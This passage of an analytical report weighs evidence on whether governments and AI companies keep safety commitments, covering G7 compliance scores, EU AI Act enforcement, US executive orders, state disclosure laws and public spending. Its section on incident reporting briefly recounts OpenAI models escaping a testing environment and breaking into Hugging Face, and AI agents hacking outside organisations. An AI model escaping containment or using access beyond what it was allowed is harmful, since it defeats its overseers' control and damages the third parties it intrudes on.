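| 6. Programme | Starts or expands a programme | Testing begins |
| 7. Legal change | Changes regulations, laws or the constitution | Parliament gives the institute a right of access to models |
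| 8. Cabinet change | Changes the membership of the cabinet | The prime minister appoints an AI minister |
| 9. Enforcement | Acts through policy or the courts, with results such as fines | A regulator fines a company that refused access |

The order is Kirton's judgement. The 2026 edition still includes a note that researchers should check the steps against past assessments, so the scale is not a tested prediction that governments at step 7 deliver more often than those at step 4. Some positions are doubtful. Attendance ranks above assigned follow-up, although a minister can attend a summit without planning to act, and an official personally responsible for a promise has a reason to pursue it. Appointing an AI minister is also usually quicker and easier than passing a law.

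More generally, the scale ranks actions by how much a government has done, while a likelihood ratio depends on how rarely governments that will not deliver take the same action, so the scale can't be read as a list of likelihood ratios. Actions that rank high are often rare among governments that fail to deliver, but a popular law with no budget attached would rank high and might still be common among governments that later stall.

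The group's own scores cannot show whether early actions predict compliance, because analysts award the scores for those same actions. If a member gets +1 for allocating money, allocating money will appear to predict compliance whatever happens afterwards. A fair test would record the actions of the first few months and compare them with a separately measured result. Records of American executive orders and climate funds come closer to this, since researchers can compare a deadline or a pledged sum with what followed.

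The group's interim reports allow a partial test of whether early scores predict final ones. Analysts scored the 20 commitments from 2025 in late December, about six months after the summit, and again in June 2026. Scores rose for 12 commitments, stayed the same for seven and fell for one. Seven had an interim average of 88% or higher, and six of those held steady or improved. Eight had an interim average below 70%, and only one of those, a promise on protecting data and communications networks, finished above 75%, rising from 63% to 88%. Commitments with low interim scores therefore seldom caught up within the year. However, the test is biased towards this finding because the final scores also count the early actions.

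### What earned full marks on AI

G7 members have complied well with the few AI commitments assessed so far. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counts 127 commitments on AI and quantum technology since 2018. The G7 Research Group had assessed four of them, all on AI, and compliance averaged 92%, against 78% for all subjects since the G7 began. Compliance is lower in the wider digital category. In an article for the 2026 Évian summit, Nancy Scott, the group's legal adviser, gives an average of 74% for 22 assessed commitments on digital technology and AI. The average was 94% for 2024 and, by December 2025, 83% for six commitments made that year.

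The 92% compliance figure rests on promises that were easy to keep. In 2019 leaders said they would "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" and share research, and compliance was 100%. In 2021 they said they would aim to rally partners around an "open and human centric" approach, and compliance was 94%. The lowest of the four scores, 75%, was for a 2018 promise to promote retraining for workers, which required governments to run or pay for something.

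The AI chapter of the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) scores members on their leaders' promise to steer AI towards greater inclusion and fairer chances in employment. Full compliance, scored as +1, required at least four "strong" actions, such as funding research, setting up retraining schemes or working with companies to create AI jobs. Members scored 0 if they took one to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones such as attending meetings and making supportive statements. Seven of the eight members scored +1, and the average was 94%.

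Canada's entry includes a CAD200 million programme to help smaller businesses adopt AI and a fund of up to CAD300 million to give them computing power. It also includes the launch of the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a CAD79.1 million investment in an Ericsson telecommunications project. Few of these were closely related to equal opportunities at work. Analysts seem to have credited AI activity in general, which makes it easier for any country with a large AI budget to score highly.

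France was the only member to get a 0. It had hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, announced an AI training module for economy ministry staff and put €400,000 into a workshop expected to create about 30 jobs. The analyst for France found plenty of verbal support but no significant money or legal reform. Yet Germany got +1 for an entry that was mostly conferences, partnerships and statements. The only funding in it was €8.3 million for a centre to help medium-sized companies use AI. Another analyst could reasonably have given the two countries the same score.

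A reversal can have little effect on a member's score if the member has taken enough other actions, as happened with the United States. Its entry lists $504 million for regional technology hubs and agreements to test new models from two developers. In January 2025 the Trump administration repealed the previous president's executive order on AI safety. Under the scoring rules, cancelling such programmes could count as acting against the commitment. The analyst decided that the repeal did not directly undermine equal opportunities at work, pointed to a later order on AI education, and left the score at +1. That is defensible for a promise about jobs, but it makes the 94% a poor measure of whether governments were keeping their promises on AI safety, because the figure does not reflect the repeal, one of the year's most important changes.

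None of the AI commitments the group has scored requires a government to do anything difficult about severe risks. The two in the 2025 assessment, on helping small businesses adopt AI and using AI in energy systems, each scored 88%. Kirton found that 21 of the 24 AI commitments made in 2018 dealt with risks, but only eight of the nearly 50 made in 2025 did. So although the G7 record covers the right governments and technology, it is a poor source of base rates for AI safety.

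### Whether the wording of a promise predicts delivery

The research group has also looked for "compliance catalysts", features of a commitment's text that might make members more likely to act, such as a deadline, a sum of money, a named organisation or a reference to international law. Anyone can read these on the day of the summit, so they would be very early indicators if they predicted compliance.

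Kirton and Rapson, in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, tested whether several features of commitments were linked to compliance, using 5,407 scores from 2008 to 2018 and controlling for the size of each economy and the year. Compliance was 12% higher when the commitment used strongly binding verbs such as "pledge" instead of weaker ones such as "support". It was 4.4% higher when ministers had met on the same subject, and 15% lower when the text contained a specific date. The scores cover only 277 commitments, each worded the same for every member, so the effective sample size for judging the effect of a phrase is closer to 277.

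Rapson and Kirton later repeated the exercise with more data. They report effects on the "probability" of compliance as large as +166%. Since members already met 62% of G7 commitments, a rise of that size would take the probability above 100%, so the figures are presumably changes in the odds. If so, binding language raises the odds of full compliance with a G20 commitment by 37%, a date lowers them by 40% and a mention of money lowers them by 55%. For a commitment that starts at the G20 average of 54%, the probability of full compliance would become roughly 62%, 41% and 35% respectively.

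Specific promises are recorded as missed more often partly because their failures are easier to detect. A date or a sum gives analysts something definite to check, whereas almost any activity satisfies a promise to support something. The lower recorded failure rate of vague promises therefore does not show that they are safer. Money that a government has paid out shows that it has begun to keep its promise, whereas a mention of money in the promise makes it harder to keep.

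The result for binding verbs is more surprising, because a stronger promise ought to be harder to keep. The coding manual has a similar finding. Twelve of the 20 priority commitments from 2025 promised to do more than before, and their interim compliance averaged 78%, compared with about 70% for the eight less ambitious ones. The manual gives the latter figure as 35% because its formula halves those scores as a penalty for low ambition. The eight-point gap might arise because leaders use strong verbs for things they already intend to do. If so, a strong verb is a mild signal of intent, and adding one to a reluctant government's promise would not improve compliance.

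Together, these features explain little of the variation in compliance. Rapson and Kirton's models, which also include economic conditions and the subject of the commitment, account for 7.3% of it in the G7 and 8.3% in the G20. Their logistic regression model correctly predicted 67% of the scores they had held back from it. Always guessing "full compliance" would be right for 62% of the G7's commitments.

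Their other model, a random forest that combines the votes of 500 decision trees, did much better, with 88% accuracy for the G7 and 86% for the G20. The article does not explain how they chose the scores held back for testing. If they drew them at random, the model could have been trained on France's and Japan's scores for a commitment before predicting Italy's score for the same one. That is much easier than predicting whether a new promise will be kept. A convincing test would use a summit that was not in the training data. Rapson and Kirton have in effect set one up by listing 20 commitments from the 2023 New Delhi summit for which they expected average compliance of only 30–50%.

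### A disagreement over international law

The evidence on one catalyst, a reference to international law, comes from small samples. *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts* (Bracht and Nguyen, 2018) used 59 cases to estimate the effect of each feature of a commitment while holding the others constant. In its first model, the coefficient is −0.361 for a reference to international law, −0.270 for a timetable of more than a year, and +0.355 for naming the core international organisation for the subject, such as the World Health Organization for health. With so few cases, these results are weak grounds for advising leaders to name the organisation and leave out the law and the long timetable.

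Two of those three numbers mean little by themselves. The model also includes the square of the variable for core organisations, with a coefficient of −0.546. The squared term implies that the variable takes values between 0 and 1, perhaps as a share of a group of commitments, since 0 and 1 are unchanged by squaring. If *x* is its value, the estimated effect is

0.355*x* − 0.546*x*²

The effect of naming the organisation is slightly positive at low values of *x*, peaking at 0.06 when *x* is about a third. It returns to zero at 0.65 and is negative above that, falling to −0.19 when *x* is 1.

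In the model, the effect of a long timetable depends on whether the commitment also names an agent, meaning a specific body that will do the work. The model adds 1.578 for commitments with both features, which changes the timetable's effect from −0.270 to +1.308. Adding up all the relevant terms gives such a commitment a predicted score of about 1.65, on a scale that ends at 1. Impossible scores are a sign that the model is fitting a few unusual cases. The online version of the table also prints the same coefficient for two different terms in the second model, probably through a copying error, so the first model is safer to use.

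*Multiple Regressions on G7/8 Compliance Catalysts* (Bracht and Nguyen, 2018), by the same researchers, covers 243 usable G7 cases and finds the opposite relationship for two of the three features. The coefficient is −0.760 for the core organisation, with a positive squared term, and +0.129 for a long timetable. International law remains negative but is weaker, at −0.151. If naming an organisation helped governments deliver, the pattern would be unlikely to reverse between two groups that share many members.

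The Global Solutions Initiative's *G20 Performance on Financial Regulation* puts compliance at 86% for financial commitments that refer to international law and 79% for those that do not, and recommends that leaders refer to it more often. The research group had assessed 27 of the 340 commitments that leaders had made on financial regulation. The 86% is the average for the two that refer to international law, and the 79% covers the other 25.

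Suppose scores on individual commitments typically differ from their average by 15 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the two groups would then be 15 × √(1/2 + 1/25), or 11 points, and the 95% interval for the seven-point gap would run from about −15 to +29. The data are therefore compatible with international law helping a great deal, making no difference or doing harm. They are too few to support or contradict Bracht and Nguyen's negative estimate, which covers all subjects and adjusts for other features.

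Small samples are common in this research. In a table in *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018), commitments that included a mechanism for members to hold themselves to account had the highest score, +0.64, compared with +0.37 for commitments with a timeline. The result is plausible and would matter for AI, but analysts had assessed only four commitments with such a mechanism. They had assessed only two of the 42 commitments with a numerical target.

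Two further problems would remain even with larger samples. The coding manual lists more than 20 catalysts. If a researcher tests 20 phrases that have no effect, using a 10% significance level, two will look significant on average. The assessed commitments are also not a random selection. The group tries to represent the whole summit, but it may also favour commitments that members can complete within the year and for which reliable information exists. Long-term, obscure promises are the most likely to stall unnoticed, and they are probably under-represented.

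An observer of AI commitments can sensibly give most features of the wording a likelihood ratio close to 1. Binding verbs and a ministerial meeting on the subject deserve a slightly higher ratio, because Kirton and Rapson's study and the later one both found them helpful. The effects of the other features are hypotheses to test on new data.

### Credibility ratings for net-zero targets

Climate researchers have tried a more direct approach, rating each promise by what the government has done about it. In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues rated their confidence in each country's net-zero emissions target as higher, lower or much lower. A target got the higher rating only if it was legally binding, a credible plan guided its implementation, and the country's current policies would already reduce its emissions over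 the next decade. The European Union met all three conditions, but about 90% of the targets they assessed got one of the two lower ratings.

Climate forecasts depend heavily on whether the lower-rated targets are counted. Rogelj and colleagues' central estimate was 2.6°C of warming by 2100 under current policies alone. Adding the higher-confidence targets reduced it to 2.4°C, adding the lower-confidence ones reduced it to 2.0°C, and including every net-zero target reduced it to 1.9°C. The less credible targets therefore accounted for 0.5°C of the 0.7°C reduction. If countries met every net-zero target and also kept all their pledges for 2030, warming would peak at about 1.7°C.

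A law makes a target harder for the next government to drop, and Rogelj and colleagues describe it as insurance against political turnover. A plan identifies the resources needed and who is responsible. The emissions path shows whether the country is already changing its behaviour. It is probably the hardest of the three conditions to fake, because a government can pass a law or publish a plan without closing any power stations. But it is also close to a measure of the result, so it comes later than the other two.

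The weakness of the ratings is that their conditions rest on what seemed sensible to experts, not on a record of which targets countries had met. No such record could exist, since most net-zero targets fall due around mid-century. Rogelj and colleagues acknowledge that neither a law nor a plan guarantees success. They add that a low rating is no reason to dismiss a target, because governments must set targets before they can implement them, and a target certain to be met would add no ambition.

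Events since 2023 are weak evidence at best. The United States had a national strategy for reaching net zero but had not written the target into law, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office. A statute is supposed to make such reversals harder. Canada did have a net-zero law, yet in April 2025 its government stopped charging consumers its carbon price, one of the main policies for reaching the target. A proper test would check whether the ratings predict countries' 2030 emissions better than the emissions path alone does.

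The scheme could easily be adapted to AI. If a government promised to have frontier models tested before release, an observer could check whether a law requires the tests, whether a published plan assigns the work and funding, and whether the institute tested the most recent models. As with the climate ratings, the third check would probably be the most informative. Requiring all three would also guard against the main fault in the G7 scores, which can give full marks for a long list of loosely related activities.

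### Election pledges

Research on election pledges is a useful check on the summit figures because it was done by different academics with larger samples. The main comparative study, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017), combined research on more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. It applied common definitions, so that a kept promise meant much the same thing in each country.

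They found that many parties that entered government were highly likely to fulfil their pledges, contrary to the popular view that politicians routinely break their word. These parties were also significantly more likely to do so than parties that stayed out of government. The best predictor was how far a governing party had to share power. Parties that governed alone fulfilled the highest share of their pledges, whether or not they had a majority in the legislature. Within coalitions, a party was more likely to fulfil a pledge if it held the post of chief executive or if one of its partners had made a similar pledge.

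This only partly fits Pressman and Wildavsky's argument that promises fail when too many people have to agree, because minority governments have to win extra votes for every bill and still did well. Control of the executive seems to have mattered more than the number of votes needed in the legislature. For AI commitments, this suggests checking who holds the relevant ministry and whether the coalition partners made the same promise. Both facts are public before any work starts, and a government cannot easily fake either.

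Election pledges and summit commitments differ in ways that affect the comparison. Voters can punish a party that breaks its pledges, and its opponents have a strong incentive to remind them, but few voters know what their leader promised at a summit. On the other hand, a leader at a summit already has a civil service to carry out the promise, while a party writes its manifesto before it knows whether it will govern.

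When a government has just made a specific AI safety promise, such as opening an institute by a certain date, a starting probability of 35–55% that it will keep the promise seems reasonable. The upper end is close to the G20's overall rate of full compliance, and the lower end reflects the poorer record of commitments that contain dates or sums of money. The range is a judgement, and the estimate should be higher within it if one party controls the executive and lower if several ministries or coalition partners have to agree. Companies need a different starting point, which can't be derived from the record of summits and elections.

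## Legal acts, required reports and notifications

Summit promises often don't specify which official must act or by when. A law or an executive order can specify both, which makes legal duties some of the easiest signals to check. The most useful duties name the body that must act, set a deadline and require the result to appear in a public register, so that the public can see a failure to act.

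A legal duty is less useful when governments or companies can meet it by doing very little. A government can designate an authority but give it no staff, and a company can file a report that commits it to almost nothing. Both problems have already appeared in Europe and the United States.

### What Article 70 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides enforcement between two levels. As Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, explains, national authorities supervise AI systems, meaning the products and services that people use, while the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Article 70 covers the national half. According to the European Commission's *Article 70*, the official online text, each member state has to take four steps:

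1. Designate at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that will test high-risk systems before sale, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market.
2. Notify the Commission of these authorities and their tasks, name one of them as the country's single point of contact, and publish contact details by 2 August 2025.
3. Give the authorities adequate money, equipment and expert staff, and review their needs every year.
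4. Report to the Commission on their money and staff, with an assessment of whether these are adequate, by 2 August 2025 and every two years after that.

An observer would learn the most from the fourth step, because an authority without money or staff can't supervise anyone. But Article 70 requires the Commission to publish only the list of contact points. The Commission passes the reports on resources to the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, and the article doesn't require anyone to publish them. The next reports are due in August 2027. Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, wrote to governments to explain what to submit, including the full list of authorities and the scope of each one's powers. If the Commission published their answers, outsiders could see which parts of the Act no one was enforcing in a given country.

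### How many states have complied

Most governments missed the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, an academic survey, found that most were behind schedule a week beforehand. Many had not announced which authority they had chosen, or had announced one without putting it into law. Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, keeps a more detailed tracker. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, it counted nine states that had designated both kinds of authority. Another 12 had a bill pending, had made an announcement or had appointed only one authority, and six had appointed none. The number with both has probably risen since. Poland's lower house had passed its bill six days before the count. Germany's bill still had to pass both houses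 of parliament in June, but *Single Point of Contact*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the country's contact point as if it already exists.

The official list of eight countries and the tracker's list of nine have only five in common: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, which contains the official list, also had entries for Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, none of which met the tracker's standard. It marked its entries for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting final national adoption. It was blank for Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, all of which the tracker counts as having designated both authorities. Finland's law had been in force since 1 January 2026.

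A register's completeness depends on the body that keeps it as well as on those who report to it. The Commission noted that it was still considering the notifications it had received, so a blank in its register might mean that a government had done nothing or that the Commission had not finished checking. To learn about one country, an observer should look for the national law or decree itself.

The figure in CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* seems to contradict both lists. A lawyer at the firm writes there that governments had to notify the Commission of their authorities, "and they complied". The 2,000 bodies are mostly existing regulators of products such as toys, lifts and fertilisers, and they include the Hellenic Recycling Agency in Greece. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, Greece had not appointed any authority under Article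 70. The firm probably counted every body that already polices a type of product into which someone might build AI, so the total could be high even if no government had made a decision about AI.

All 27 member states have met another duty under the same Act, which was to name the bodies that protect fundamental rights and will have access to documents about high-risk AI. The six states that had appointed no authority under Article 70 had named 62 of these bodies between them, including 20 in Belgium and 19 in Austria. The bodies generally existed already, so a ministry only had to list them. Because every government did this, naming them has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and doesn't help distinguish governments that are carrying out the Act from those that aren't.

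Designating an Article 70 authority usually takes legislation, so a designation is harder to make and more informative. A bill is weaker evidence. Luxembourg introduced its bill in December 2024 and had not passed it 18 months later. Germany's cabinet adopted a draft in February 2026, six months after the designation deadline. A bill's parliamentary stages can serve as interim deadlines, and an observer should lower the estimated chance that the commitment will be carried out when a bill has not moved for several months.

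Article 70 also provides a rough base rate. Nine of the 27 states (33%) met the duty, slightly below the 35–55% range suggested earlier for a specific AI promise by a government. The duty was binding, and the Commission may open infringement proceedings against a state that fails to meet it. But this is only one duty, and the 27 governments faced the same distractions at the same time, including a debate in Brussels over whether to postpone parts of the Act. The low rate is still a reason to be wary of raising an estimate just because a promise is legally binding.

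### Whether early designators have supervised anyone

Denmark is the best case to examine because it was the first state to designate its authorities. PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* reports that the Danish parliament passed an implementing law on 8 May 2025 that named three authorities. The law took effect on the day of the EU deadline. In September 2026, about 13 months later, the Danish Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first supervision cases on prohibited AI practices, some of them in telemarketing.

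The Danish law covered only the practices that the AI Act bans outright. A second bill, meant to arrange supervision of the other rules, lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026. When the Act's transparency rules, including a duty to label deepfakes, came into force in August, Denmark had not decided who would enforce them. In B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), Johan Busse, the chair of the country's Data Ethics Council, objected that people who find an unlabelled deepfake have no real way to complain. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year. An industry representative pointed out that companies can't postpone compliance in the same way.

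Denmark therefore appears as "clear" in the June tracker even though it lacked a supervisor for rules that took effect less than two months later. Ireland has a milder form of the problem. Euronews (2025) reported that after designating some 15 existing bodies, the Irish government described the country as among the few fully ready to enforce the rules. The national AI office that would coordinate those bodies was not due until August 2026.

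There is less evidence from other early states. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states shared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board in November 2026. This suggests Denmark is not alone, but "experience" could refer to completed cases or to difficulty hiring inspectors.

Even so, a designation is moderate evidence of enforcement, and its absence is close to conclusive evidence that there is none. An authority needs a legal mandate before it can supervise anyone, so nearly every state that is supervising companies must have designated one. Suppose, for illustration, that three of the 27 states were actively supervising and that all three were among the nine with both authorities. Six of the other 24 states, or 25%, would also have designated both. Designation would then be four times as likely in a state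 that was supervising as in one that wasn't (a likelihood ratio of 4), and it would raise the chance that a given state was supervising from 11% to 33%. A missing designation would lower that chance to zero. In practice, a missing designation isn't quite conclusive because the tracker's categories are imperfect. Spain counts as only partly compliant because it lacks a notifying authority, yet it set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023.

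For the next year or two, inactivity by a national authority will be hard to interpret, because the EU has postponed much of what these authorities will eventually enforce. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems are delayed until December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report on the Act. Because legislators can move legal deadlines, an observer should record the original dates. Otherwise a government that was two years late could appear to be on time.

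### American executive orders

Through an executive order, an American president can require federal agencies to act by a certain date without waiting for Congress. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2022) examined 45 requirements from two executive orders and a 2020 law. They could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of them. Of the agencies they examined, 88% had not published the required plans describing their authority to regulate AI.

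The 40% figure is a lower limit on how much agencies had done, since some may have complied without telling the public. The missing plans are much stronger evidence of failure to comply, because agencies were required to publish them.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had many more deadlines, and the Stanford group divided it into 150 requirements. After 90 days, the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due by then, and after a year it reported more than 100 completed actions, all on schedule. The Stanford researchers looked for public evidence at the 90-day mark and could not confirm every item the White House had listed as complete. Some actions left little public evidence. For example, nine agencies had sent risk assessments on critical infrastructure to the Department of Homeland Security, but the public could not read them. The White House may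 well have been right about the unconfirmed items, but it was reporting on its own performance, so the fair way to record them is as "reported complete", separately from "verified".

When agencies did publish later filings, most left out their safeguards for risky uses of AI. The Stanford group studied compliance plans from 42 agencies and found that about 37 (88%) named a body responsible for governing AI, 14 (33%) specified safeguards for risky uses, and nine (21%) explained how the safeguards worked. Explaining a safeguard takes more work than appointing a committee by memo, because someone must first have designed the safeguard.

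When almost everyone sends a signal, it cannot be strong evidence. Let *s* be the share of agencies that show the signal and *q* the share that are really carrying out the policy. In the best case for the signal, every agency in the second group shows it. The rest of the agencies that show it, *s* − *q* of the total, then belong to the 1 − *q* that are not carrying out the policy. The likelihood ratio can therefore be no higher than

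(1 − *q*) / (*s* − *q*)

as long as *s* is larger than *q*. If half of the agencies are carrying out the policy and 88% have named a governance body, the limit is 0.5 divided by 0.38, or 1.3. Seeing a governance body would raise an observer's estimate from 50% to 57% at most. The formula sets no such limit on the explanation of safeguards, because only 21% of agencies provided one and all of them might be among those that are doing the work. It could still turn out to be weak evidence, if agencies with good writers and idle inspectors produced most of the explanations. But it has room to be strong, and the governance body does not.

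The limit applies only when a signal is present. The 12% of agencies that failed to name a governance body have probably not managed the harder steps either, since naming one is the easiest.

### What the new laws reveal about companies

Until recently, nearly all public evidence about AI companies' safety work came from documents the companies chose to publish. Laws in three American states and the EU now require companies to disclose some of this evidence.

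| Law | Start | What companies must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The state can seek penalties, but no routine audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register; publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The state can impose fines, but no routine audit |
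| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in the other two states | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Document models; for the most capable ones, assess and reduce severe risks | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |

The trade publication The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York has already opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

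Registration is the simplest of these signals. It shows that a company accepts that the law applies to it, but not how good its safety work is. A large developer missing from the register after 1 January 2027 would need to explain why.

Incident reports should be more revealing, but outsiders will see little of them. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. A summary with few incidents would be hard to interpret, because companies might have had few, failed to notice them, or decided that an event fell outside the legal definition. In the first years, it is probably a better sign if a company reports some incidents than if it reports none.

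A serious incident can fall outside a reporting system. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises reporting that it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. An observer should check whether a reporting duty covers a given kind of event before drawing conclusions from an absence of reports.

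The Commission's actions are now a signal as well. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 1 September it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). By October it was looking into AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations; *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes this as an investigation. In November it asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response.

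Using a power within a month of receiving it is better evidence than most of the national designations provide. But letters require the least effort of the Commission's tools, and a regulator that intended to avoid conflict with American companies might also send them. The next steps would be for the Commission to evaluate a model itself, order a company to change something, and fine it or take a model off the market. A first evaluation by the Commission would be much stronger evidence than another round of letters. It would also address a weakness raised in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves.

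The maximum fines are much larger in the EU than under the American laws. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act has the same limit for a first violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum is $600 million, while the company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. In Fearon's terms, the EU rules can tie a company's hands if the company expects the Commission to enforce them. The American fines alone hardly do so, although a violation could also damage a company's reputation or help someone suing it.

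### Anthropic's two frameworks

SB 53 gives large developers wide freedom over what to put in the frameworks they must follow. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic supplemented its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy with a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the new requirements. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compares the two documents on behalf of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. She finds that the compliance framework is significantly thinner and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In her view, only this vague document is enforceable, not the detailed Responsible Scaling Policy.

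When Anthropic published the compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework was how it would comply with SB 53 and similar rules. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. These separate purposes explain why Anthropic wanted two documents, but not why the binding one contains so little.

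One possible reason is legal caution. If a company can be penalised for breaking its published rules, each specific rule adds to its risk, and a lawyer will advise it to promise no more than the law demands. Gallagher argues that a $1 million fine does little to deter companies of this size. But Anthropic's decision to write a separate document instead of filing its detailed policy suggests that it took the legal exposure seriously, perhaps because of lawsuits and publicity more than the fine. A duty to comply with its own rules can therefore lead a company to weaken them, at least in the legally binding version.

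Laws that leave the content to companies have a reasonable defence. Gallagher cites Dean Ball's argument that SB 53's lack of detailed prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A thin legal document does no harm by itself if the company continues to follow the fuller one. But the company can revise the fuller one whenever it likes, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

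Publishing a framework under SB 53 deserves a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that a company is carrying out its commitments, since every large developer has to publish one and can keep it vague. Comparing the company's voluntary policy with its binding framework is more informative. If the company moves a specific safeguard from the voluntary policy into the binding framework, it accepts a penalty for failure that it could have avoided, which is stronger evidence of commitment. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy deserves less confidence than its wording suggests.

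The Illinois audits could have the same weakness. Gallagher expects that an auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is easy to satisfy. When the first audits arrive in 2028, the most important detail will be which document the auditors tested the company against. A clean audit would be good evidence that the company is carrying out its commitments if that document lists specific safeguards, but it would add almost no evidence if the document contains only general statements of intent.

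State laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose replacing them with a federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress agreed, the registers and incident reports could disappear, and outsiders would again depend on what companies chose to disclose.

### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any intention to require licences, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. It reports that on 12 June, after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls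 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The government is clearly doing something, since one that only wanted to appear active would be unlikely to force a leading company to withdraw its best products. But outsiders can't tell whether it is doing what was promised. The withdrawal might have followed a careful test that found a dangerous ability, or officials might have acted on a general worry or in the course of a dispute with the company. Without published criteria, outsiders can't check the decision against a rule. A model released on schedule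 is no easier to interpret, because the government may have tested it and found nothing wrong, run out of time, or never asked for it.

As with undisclosed contracts, hearing nothing about a test is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because testing is secret. Suppose the government would test 90% of new frontier models if it were carrying out the framework and 10% if it were not, and that outsiders hear about one test in twenty. The chance of hearing nothing about a particular model is then 95.5% in the first case and 99.5% in the second, a likelihood ratio of 0.96. A confirmed test would have a ratio of 9, so it is worth searching system cards and congressional testimony for mentions of one. The ratio of 9 holds only if tests are equally likely to become public in both cases. If companies disclosed only the tests they passed, a few disclosures could make a sporadic programme look routine.

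Some of this can reasonably be kept secret, because test results could show attackers what a model can do and companies have trade secrets to protect. Neither reason applies to a list of which models the government examined and when. Such a list would at least let outsiders count how many new models the government had tested before release.

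## Money and procurement

The American testing framework can stay hidden because tests leave few public records. Public spending leaves more, because democratic governments generally need their legislature's approval to spend money, and they usually publish their larger contracts and report afterwards what they paid. An observer can often trace promised money from the announcement to the government's accounts.

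### From announcement to payment

Public money goes through four stages. The documents in the table are British, and the times are rough estimates for a new programme.

| Stage | What has happened | Where it appears | Time after the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | A minister has named a sum | Press release, answer in Parliament | Same day |
| Appropriated | Parliament has voted the money | Main and Supplementary Estimates | Up to a year |
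| Contracted | A department has agreed to buy something specific | Notices on the Find a Tender website | Six months to two years |
| Paid | The money has left the department | Annual accounts | One to three years |

A minister can announce funding before the government has found the money. An appropriation is better evidence, because the government has chosen to fund that promise over others, but the money may still go unspent. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits British government departments, reports that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024-25. DSIT funds the country's AI Security Institute, whose budget for the four years from April 2026 is £240 million, so the department's total spending would barely change if the institute spent nothing.

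Spending is harder for a new minister to cut once a contract has been signed. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had £21.7 billion of long-term contracts that it could not cancel, equal to 34% of its allocation for the four years to 2028-29.

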